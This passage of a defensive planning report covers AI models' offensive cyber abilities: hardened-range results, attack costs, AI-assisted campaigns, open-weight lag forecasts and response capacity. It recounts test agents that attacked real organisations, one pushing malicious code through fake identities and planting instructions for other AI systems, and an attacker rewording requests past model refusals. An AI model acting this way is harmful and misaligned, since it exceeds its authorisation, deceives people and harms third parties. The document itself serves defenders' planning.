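The network has three separately administered parts, for corporate work, management and research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other protections, including single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection (software on each machine that blocks or reports suspicious activity). The models started with a connection to the network but no account on it. AISI told them only that their goal was to gain administrative control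 of the research systems.

| Model | Range | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (May) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra covers only runs that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had spent five months building the range and had expected it to hold for much longer, according to its chief executive, Henry de Zoete. The models formed hypotheses about the services they were attacking, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI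 had not seen on its earlier ranges.

GPT-5.6 Sol was probably at least as capable as its predecessor, GPT-5.5, which could sometimes get through The Last Ones. Zero Energy's controls stopped GPT-5.6 Sol every time, but failed every time against the next generation. A block rate therefore describes how a set of controls performs against a particular model, and a planner who records that "our internal controls stop 90% of attacks" should also record which models that assumes.

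The number of serious breaches can rise sharply even if the number of attempts stays the same. Suppose an organisation's outer defences stop 95 of every 100 attempts. If 30% of the attempts that get through lead to a serious breach, the organisation has 1.5 serious breaches per 100 attempts, rising to 5 if all of them do.

Plans should not assume, however, that every attacker can already do this. AISI had switched off the models' misuse safeguards, which an ordinary customer would have to get round. The best open-weight model AISI had tested by the summer got only about as far on The Last Ones as the older Claude Opus 4.5.

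Zero Energy also lacked some basic controls and some slightly more advanced ones. Its patches dated from before September 2026, so they were at least ten weeks old when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Vendors almost certainly fixed some critical flaws in those weeks, and Cyber Essentials requires organisations to install such fixes within 14 days, so a real company in this state would probably have failed certification. If the models used any of those flaws, patching on time would have blocked at least that route.

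AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that keeps stored login secrets in a protected area of memory, because it did not work well on the simulated machines. The feature does not protect the central database of accounts, so it might have slowed the models down without stopping the last step. An error in the router's configuration also let the models reach protected internal services directly, although AISI had intended them to break into the outer machines first.

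The range was probably harder to attack than a typical company in other ways, because it had no old, half-forgotten systems and no real users to deceive. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on, so the results are a poor guide to attacks on cloud accounts.

The most important omission for incident response is that there was no monitoring team and no human or AI to respond. The endpoint protection worked automatically. In April, AISI said it planned ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Of these, Zero Energy has only the endpoint tools. Even the fastest run lasted more than five hours, which is long enough for a responder to isolate a machine or disable an account if an alert reaches someone with authority to act. An AI attacker that expected defenders might work more quietly, but that would probably slow it down.

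Zero Energy is therefore good evidence that prevention alone can fail against the best models, but weak evidence about how well prevention works when combined with a quick response. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

### What an attempt costs

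Attackers will use a model on more targets if each attempt is cheap. Marcus Hutchins, who writes as MalwareTech, estimated that each of Mythos Preview's attempts on The Last Ones cost $2,500 to $12,500. Three in ten attempts succeeded, so each success would have cost about $8,000 to $42,000, and he argued that a criminal could easily hire several people for that money. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a run of the same length with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at roughly $85.

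Some of the gap comes from the price of the model. Hutchins's range works out at $25 to $125 per million tokens, which matches Anthropic's input and output prices for Mythos Preview. The prices for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were a fifth of that, $5 and $25. At Mythos Preview's prices, AISI's $85 run would have cost about $425.

The rest probably comes from cached text. An AI agent works in many small steps, and at each one the software sends the model the history of the attack so far, including what just happened. Most of the 100 million tokens are therefore repeats of the same text. AI companies can store text they have already processed and charge much less to reread it. Anthropic charges about a tenth of the normal reading price.

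AISI's figure of $85 works out to $0.85 per million tokens, well below Opus's normal input price of $5, so most of the text must have been cached. For example, a run might consist of 96.5 million tokens of cached text, 2.5 million of new text and 1 million of output. At Opus prices these would cost about $48, $13 and $25, or $86 in total. The real proportions may differ, but a large difference would change the total.

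Hutchins's lower figure assumes that the model writes almost nothing and that everything it reads is charged at full price. His upper figure assumes it writes all 100 million tokens, which no agent would do. A more realistic estimate for Mythos Preview is around $430 per attempt, or about $1,400 per success at the April success rate and $700 at the May rate.

Results from Zero Energy also suggest that Hutchins's figures are too high. Zorz gives a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens, so it cost around $2.30 per million. Every completed run succeeded, so there were no failed runs to include in the cost, and the network was much better defended than the one Hutchins wrote about. The fastest run cost about $50.

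These figures cover only the use of the model. A real attacker also has to find targets, set up servers, get round safeguards and pay for failed attempts. However, some attackers do not pay list prices. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has found attackers using cheap open-weight models and buying access to closed models from illegal resellers.

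For planning, the rough cost of an attempt matters more than the exact price. At $10,000 an attempt, attackers would mostly save AI for valuable targets, but at a few hundred dollars, a small firm that could pay even a modest ransom may be worth attacking. Small organisations therefore can't rely on the cost of AI to protect them.

### Attacks on real organisations in 2026

Evidence that criminals use these tools is newer than Hutchins's article, which argued that most had not adopted AI. In late September 2026, Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC said it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It added that attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses and that the attack tools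 gave a typical attacker no new capability. In its view, AI mainly gives organisations that neglect basic security less room for error.

Three campaigns against Japanese organisations show what those basics were. TrendAI, Trend Micro's enterprise security division, analysed three servers that the attackers had left exposed with their tools, target lists, logs and results on them. *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) summarises TrendAI's findings.

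Only the first campaign was clearly AI-driven. In October 2026, its operator used CyberStrikeAI, an openly available security-testing tool, to divide the work among 44 AI agents. The agents tested weaknesses at at least 19 organisations, 16 or more of them in Japan, though not all were necessarily breached. They wrote a report on each organisation in the same format. In the second campaign, a person led the attack and used a model to speed up planning and tool-building. In the third, an experienced operator used AI only to develop tools and scripts.

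Secure configuration would have made the clearest difference in the second campaign. One victim had left a server for geographic data exposed with its default credentials. Changing them or using a firewall rule to block outsiders from the login page would have prevented this entry. Patching would have made no difference, because the attacker could log in. The attacker took land and commercial records, Windows credentials and email data. Limited privileges and segmentation might have confined the theft to the data the server needed to hold.

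Patching matters most in the third campaign, which targeted network equipment from Cisco, Citrix, F5 and Yamaha, partly through published flaws. Installing the fixes beforehand would have protected an organisation against the use of those flaws. But the operator also used management functions and credentials found in configuration files, which patches do not address. Restricting access to management pages and replacing exposed credentials would help with these. Anti-malware software on staff computers would probably have done little, since it does not run on most network equipment.

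Multi-factor authentication would have helped wherever an attacker had only a password. The platform in the first campaign could also produce fake login pages in Japanese. Some fake login pages immediately pass a victim's password and one-time code to the real site and keep the resulting session, though it is not clear whether any of the platform's pages did this. Passkeys and hardware security keys resist this technique because they work only with the genuine site.

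Backups probably wouldn't have helped in these campaigns, since there is no sign in the summary that anyone encrypted data. They would matter more against the ransomware operator that Sophos described.

TrendAI concludes that attackers with AI are still "looking for unlocked doors" but can try thousands of them. The three cases fit that description, although they all involve operators careless enough to leave their own servers exposed. The cases show that basic controls would have stopped some real intrusions, but they don't show what proportion of all AI-driven attacks those controls stop.

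Frontier models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also accidentally attacked real systems during security tests in summer 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. These models were more capable than those available to most criminals but still often used the easiest method, so removing exposed credentials seems worthwhile even against a strong attacker.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber exercise that AISI conducted in July 2026, with internet access allowed and the models' protective filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but the project's maintainer refused.

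AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but noted that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. Its monitoring detected unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Logging and a quick decision to stop worked well once somebody noticed the problem, but detection took much longer than containment.

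### Testing an organisation's own controls

The most relevant test of an organisation's controls is on its own systems, because neither AISI's ranges nor breaches at other organisations can show whether a particular network would withstand an attack. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* makes a similar point about defence, noting that a high benchmark score does not necessarily mean a model will find and fix real flaws.

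Over two weeks, AISI staff used several frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of AISI's cloud platform, where changes are tested before they go live. They found and fixed several real problems. Smaller organisations can hire a testing firm to do the same, and testing a copy is safer than testing the live system.

Marcus Hutchins, who writes as MalwareTech, recommends "assumed-breach" tests, which start by giving the testers a foothold, such as a staff computer, an internet-facing server or an employee's credentials. The organisation then sees whether the testers can reach something a real attacker would want. Hutchins argues that preventive measures or automatic rules should stop the testers, with the monitoring team as the last line of defence. He also warns against testers who try to win by any means, because this prepares the organisation for unlikely attacks.

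A useful test record shows, for each stage, whether a control blocked the tester, only raised an alert or missed the activity. An alert should count as a block only if the response team acted on it before the tester moved on. The record should also name the AI model the testers used, and the organisation should repeat the test when a much stronger model appears.

AI makes it affordable to repeat a test many times, but even a long run of failed attacks doesn't prove that the controls are reliable. If an agent fails in all 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 17%, or higher if every attempt failed at the same obstacle. Organisations using AI agents for these tests should restrict the agents' internet access and monitor them as they run, because AISI's incident shows that a test agent may go beyond the exercise.

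### What basic controls let through

An organisation with all the basic controls in place is still exposed to some kinds of attack, the clearest case being zero-days. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber abilities, reports that the model discovered and exploited several zero-days in widely used software and mobile systems, which GPT-5.6 Sol had not found. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the relevant parties, but an attacker with the same ability would find flaws that no patching deadline can cover. MalwareTech points out that an attacker who uses a zero-day still lands on a machine the organisation controls and has to take further steps, which defenders can detect.

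A stolen live session bypasses multi-factor authentication because the real user has already logged in. Attacks through suppliers and staff are hard to stop because the organisation has chosen to trust them. A malicious update can arrive through the normal channel, and a help-desk worker can reset an account for a convincing caller. The agent in AISI's test tried both kinds of deception at once, by offering harmful code to a trusted project and inventing people to vouch for it. It failed because one person was suspicious, and a plan should not rely on that happening every time.

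Internal AI tools are the newest of these routes. An assistant that reads email, documents or code may follow instructions an attacker has hidden in them, and it acts with whatever access its owner gave it. AISI's test agent tried to plant such instructions where other AI systems might read them. The second Japanese campaign also targeted platforms that run AI workflows, apparently to obtain computing capacity cheaply. Few official lists of basic controls were written with AI tools in mind, so organisations need to add these tools to the plan themselves.

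| Route | Why basic controls may miss it | What can still limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days | No patch exists when the attack begins | Fewer internet-facing services, segmentation, and automatic isolation when a machine behaves suspiciously |
| Stolen live sessions | The real user has already passed multi-factor authentication | Short sessions, sessions tied to one device, and a quick way to end them all |
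| Trusted suppliers | The code or connection arrives through an approved channel | Narrow supplier access, review of outside code, and a tested way to disconnect a supplier |
| Persuaded staff | Someone with the authority to approve a request approves it | Calling back on a known number, and a second approver for account resets and payments |
| Hijacked internal AI tools | The tool uses access that it legitimately has | Minimal permissions, human approval for sensitive actions, separate logs, and an off switch that responders may use |

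## Estimating how soon frontier attack skills become freely available

Ordinary criminals cannot yet freely use GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, the models that took over AISI's hardened network, because OpenAI runs them behind safeguards. That protection will end when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The open-weight lag, the time open-weight models take to match frontier models, is the best available guide to when that will happen. Most measurements in 2026 have put the lag between four and seven months.

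### What defenders lose when weights are public

A company that sells access to a closed model can monitor requests, block dangerous ones, ban accounts and withdraw the model, because requests pass through its servers. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that these measures stop working once people can run the model on their own machines. Attacks also become harder to trace to a particular model, because only the attacker has records of its use.

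Anthropic could warn victims of the 2025 espionage campaign, but nobody can warn the victim when an attacker runs an open-weight model privately. The response plan therefore has to rely on the organisation's own logs and alerts to detect such an intrusion.

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, and this safeguard remains when they release the weights. But users can retrain the model to stop refusing, or suppress the internal activity that produces refusals (a method called abliteration). Often they don't need to do either. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building exploits step by step with no stated malicious purpose.

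The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the benchmark on it. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in ability. The difference in refusals may matter more than this gap in ability to anyone choosing a model to misuse.

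Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was no better protected. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The work comes from Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the government tests of GLM-5.2 are consistent with its findings.

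Open-weight models help defenders too. A response team can run one on its own machines and analyse evidence without sending it to an outside company. Hugging Face, which hosts most of the world's open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach in 2026.

### How to measure a lag

An evaluator gives the same tests to open-weight and closed models, finds the closed model that scores about as well as the best open-weight one, and counts the months between their releases. If an open-weight model from June matches a closed model from February, the lag on those tests is four months.

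The estimate depends partly on which dates the evaluator uses, because developers often announce an open-weight model before they publish the weights. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. Planners need to know the lag until attackers can download the model, which can therefore be up to two weeks longer than the lag between announcements.

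The choice of tests makes a larger difference. On an easy test, both models score close to 100% and the lag seems to vanish. Published tests can also leak into training data, which raises scores without improving skill. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's general ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own private software-engineering test. Lags estimated from developers' own scores are therefore likely to be too short.

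The estimated lag between closed and open-weight models also cannot be more precise than the gaps between closed-model releases. If closed models come out in November and February, and an open-weight model scores between them, the evaluator has to measure the lag from one of those releases or give a range.

### The UK study of July 2026

The most detailed public measurement is AISI's July 2026 study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, then the two leading candidates for the most capable open-weight model. AISI used short tasks that each test a particular skill, and cyber ranges that test whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish.

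The 70 short tasks included finding and exploiting flaws, attacking web applications, breaking weak encryption and working out what a finished program does. AISI graded them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suited a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

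GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. This held at all four levels of difficulty, although there were only eight expert tasks, too few to show much about the top level. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. AISI repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks in its collection and 50 million tokens per task, and found the same matches.

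The lag was longer on the ranges. In The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out just under seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models for cyber work even at release.

AISI combined these results into an estimated lag of four to seven months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had given six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed. AISI did not publish those earlier tests in detail, so it is hard to judge how much of the narrowing is real and how much reflects the timing of particular model releases.

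At the developers' advertised prices, the open-weight models were also cheaper to run:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One range run of 100 million tokens | About $85 | About $46 | $1.19 |
| One short task, compared with Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | $6.12 | – |
| One short task, compared with Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | – | $0.28 |

The task prices cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. For the price of one range run with Opus, an attacker could buy about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those runs would be much less useful if they all failed at the same obstacle, but an attacker targeting thousands of poorly protected organisations may not need the better model.

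AISI regards the range results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer ranges, and it cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the technical skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The ranges also had no active defenders. AISI made no special effort to maximise the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It cautioned that its results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The best closed models were already well ahead. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed The Last Ones on average.

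### Other ways of measuring it

Lyptus Research measured models by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete about half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a human expert. The Decoder reports that the study used 291 tasks and found open-weight models 5.7 months behind closed ones, in the middle of AISI's range. The best models' time horizon had also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, which implies that open-weight models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

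Lyptus also found that a model's score depends heavily on how many tokens it can use. With ten million tokens per task instead of two million, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is almost 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the recent rate. An attacker who gives a cheap open-weight model five times as many tokens might therefore make up for its whole lag behind frontier models, if it benefits as much as GPT-5.3 Codex did. GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 suggests that it may not.

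The research group Epoch AI combines several cyber benchmarks into one index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored about as well on this index as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of only four months since January 2026. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since one describes a single model and the other is an average, but they suggest that open-weight developers find cyber skills harder to match than most other skills.

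### Three open-weight models released since July

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the cyber range The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps, so Kimi K3 was about five months behind on this range.

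Kimi K3 was weaker at turning software flaws into working attacks. The two institutes tested this with ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web-page code. A model earns partial credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to taking control of it. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never reached the last stage, running code of its choice, which the leading models reached for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Attackers usually need that stage, so the 32% score overstates how useful Kimi K3 would be to them.

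Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 could complete at least one of the firm's long attack scenarios. No publicly evaluated model had completed any by the end of 2025, and closed models first did so in early 2026. Irregular thinks the remaining gap is mostly in reliability over long operations, since Kimi K3 already has the basic security knowledge.

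Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company trained it specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known flaws. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists scores of 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 on the same test and 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench.

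Outside testers found the model strong at cyberattacks, but less so at long ones. It completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* describes another test, in which the model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It built working attacks on six versions of the browser for roughly $1,000 per version, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. This was a controlled test, but it shows that an open-weight model can now do a kind of work that used to take a specialist.

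The closest match to a leading closed model so far is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October with weights following in November. Mythos 5 dates from June, so Kimi K3.1 Pro came out between four and five months later, and its weights about five months later. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) gives the scores. On a small company network called Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither model could take over the Zero Energy range, and none of the ranges had human defenders.

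Each successful attack cost about $42. If that figure excludes failed runs, including them would raise the cost on Doing Life to around $140 per success.

Ten attempts per model are too few to establish that the two models perform equally well. If one had a true success rate of 20% and the other 50%, the weaker model would still do at least as well in about one in nine such comparisons. Results on the harder range also suggest similar performance, but the data support only the claim that the models are "roughly comparable".

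| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| 291 timed tasks | Open-weight models in general | Closed models in general | 5.7 months |
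| Combined cyber index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The best of early 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Three newer ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4–5 months |

### Testing the method on Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one would match it between August and November 2026.

There was reason to expect a longer wait. Ho concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If open-weight models had kept following the old trend, they would have needed those seven months on top of the usual lag, and would have matched Mythos Preview between March and June 2027.

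Whether freely available models have caught up with frontier ones depends on the skill, and they may have done so early at finding flaws. SecureWorld's *Alert* cites tests by the security company Semgrep and reporting by The Wall Street Journal that placed GLM-5.2 in roughly the same range as Mythos on narrow flaw-finding tasks in June, two months after the announcement.

In August, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Fasano and colleagues liken its ability to that of Mythos Preview, and *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the result as a near match. Z.ai measured GLM-5.3 at 54.4% on ExploitBench, 2.8 points below the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. Differences in test set-up can easily move a score that much. For example, CAISI alone measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, while its joint assessment with AISI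 gave 24%.

Kimi K3.1 Pro probably reached Mythos Preview's level on whole attacks when its weights were released in November, at the very end of the forecast window. This is an inference from AISI's comparison of Kimi with Mythos 5, a later model that is unlikely to be weaker than Mythos Preview at this work. On Epoch's combined index, however, GLM-5.3 had only reached the frontier level of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

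So the forecast was about right for exploits and whole attacks, which is encouraging, but one success doesn't prove much about a method that predicts a four-month window. Nobody specified in advance which test would count as a match, so a sceptic could use Epoch's index to argue that the forecast failed. A planner can avoid this problem by tying the lag to a particular skill and test, such as "completes an attack on a range like Doing Life".

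The forecast also shows that a large jump by a closed model doesn't guarantee defenders extra time. The NCSC now expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027, which is consistent with the four-to-seven-month lag.

### What could shorten or lengthen the lag

Open-weight developers can catch up faster through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This is much cheaper than discovering everything independently. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory accusing AI companies based in China of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against US firms. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models.

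The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly on exploits. Closed models' safeguards block many requests for exploit code, so a developer copying their answers would get many good examples of programming but few of attacks. This would fit Epoch's finding that the lag is longer for cyber skills than for general ability. Better protection against copying would probably lengthen the lag, but models can also acquire the skills in practice environments, such as those Z.ai used.

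Developers can also leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data, which should lengthen the lag. The effect may be limited, because general programming and planning skills are probably enough for much of an attack. Anyone with the weights could also train the model further on the missing material, and De Gregorio notes that further training takes far fewer resources than training a model from scratch.

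Companies may respond by keeping their strongest models internal, or by limiting access as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This makes copying harder and should lengthen the lag. It would also make the lag harder to measure, because outside evaluators might never test the internal models, and planners would then get less warning. An open-weight model could match every publicly available model, making the lag appear to be zero even if the best internal models were a year ahead.

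After a model's weights are released, there is a further delay because attackers need software to connect the model to attack tools and manage a long operation. In June, a researcher quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) thought that most criminals still lacked the skill to use AI at large scale, and that many AI-written exploits seen so far were poor. This delay may be shrinking, since one capable person can publish such software for everyone else to use. CyberStrikeAI, which was used in one of the campaigns against Japanese organisations, is openly available.

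Hardware is a smaller obstacle than the size of these models suggests, because attackers can rent the servers they need and models are becoming more efficient. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, which take up roughly 744 gigabytes of memory in the compressed form CAISI used, so it needs a server with several data-centre chips. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts the newer and more capable GLM-5.3 at 320 billion parameters, less than half as many.

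### Whether the lag is the right thing to watch

The lag between closed and open-weight models would matter less if attackers could already get what they needed from closed ones. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker with limited skills who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The security firm OALABS reconstructed the case from the hacker's own files. He told the models he was running an authorised test, often gave only vague instructions, and let Claude work out the rest. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 raised one policy objection and Opus 4.5 raised nine, and he got past all of them by rewording his requests.

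Uren concludes that governments should put less effort into guarding models and more into improving security, because nobody can reliably distinguish a criminal's request from a professional tester's without knowing who is asking. On this view, an organisation that treats the lag as time left to prepare is relying on model safeguards that attackers have already got past.

AISI instead regards the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses. Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. There is also some evidence that the strictest safeguards work. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) describes cases of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. All involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found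 no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, which have stronger protections against cyber misuse. However, it can report only the misuse it detects, and Mythos had few users, so this is moderate evidence at best.

The two views mostly concern different levels of skill. Opus 4.5 was enough to break into those 14 companies, and open-weight models reached its level on The Last Ones by June 2026. No lag remains for attacks of that kind, so every plan should assume that any attacker can carry them out. The lag still matters for the abilities of the newest closed models, because most criminals can't use those models freely. But some will get access early through stolen or resold accounts, or by using prompts that get past the safeguards. The end of the lag is therefore a better estimate of when a skill becomes common than of when criminals first use it.

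### Turning a lag into review dates

A planner can set review dates once a closed model first defeats a defence that the organisation relies on. Stronger defences should be in place within four months of that model's release, which is the short end of the measured range. The short end is safer because finishing three months late would leave the organisation exposed to anyone who can download a model with the same skills, while finishing three months early only means spending some money sooner.

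GPT-6 Astra's takeover of Zero Energy is a good example for an organisation that depends on hardened but unmonitored internal systems. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, already ranked GPT-6 Astra among the best models on 23 October 2026. If that is treated as the release date, the four-to-seven-month lag would end between 23 February and 23 May 2027. An organisation that needs three months to set up round-the-clock monitoring would have had to start by 23 November 2026 to be ready for the earlier date.

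An organisation that has missed its starting date should do the quickest work first. Removing unneeded services from the internet and approving containment steps in advance can be done in days, whereas dividing a network may take most of a year.

The organisation should move the deadline earlier if an open-weight model reaches the same level sooner than expected. In 2026, developers typically published a strong model's weights within two weeks of announcing it. That is too little time for a new project, but enough to check that urgent patches are in place and that the people who can authorise containment are reachable. If no open-weight model has reached that level after seven months, the organisation should keep the stronger defences, because one probably will later.

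The plan needs a review at least every four months, even if no new model triggers one, because an open-weight model could catch up with the frontier in that time. Each review should record the lag used, the test behind it and the date of the measurement. AISI's estimate of the lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months in about a year, so a plan that still used the 2025 figure would set its deadlines at least two months too late.

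## Deciding how much response capacity to hold

Stronger defences take months to build and will not stop every attack, so an organisation also needs people to handle the intrusions that succeed. It can employ them, reserve them under contract or look for them once an incident starts. The argument for holding more response capacity than in earlier years is that some attacks will get through, more of them will come at once, and outside help may be unavailable when they do.

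### The case for a larger team

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies endorsed the first premise when they published *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a statement that six senior officials signed on 22 June. The agencies warn that "breaches will occur" and urge leaders to test response plans, train teams and focus on fast containment and recovery. The statement contains no figures, so it doesn't help an organisation decide how many responders it needs. There is also good evidence for the premise beyond the agencies' authority. Zero-days and stolen sessions get past sound basic controls, and GPT-6 Astra took over AISI's hardened network in every run it finished.

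One person can now direct many AI agents, so more attacks can happen at once. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a hacker whose agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites over a few weeks from 25 September. They breached about 100 companies, including the farm-equipment maker Deere, using roughly $5,000 worth of AI. If every victim had needed two responders for ten days, the response would have taken 2,000 person-days, or 67 people working for a month. Many of the breaches probably needed less work, but even a quarter of that total would fully occupy a fair-sized response firm.

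But the number of targets is a poor guide to the number of victims. EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026) summarises an October campaign documented by the security company CrowdStrike. Over 11 days, a human operator oversaw agents that targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, working on several at once. CrowdStrike confirmed follow-on activity at nine of the organisations.

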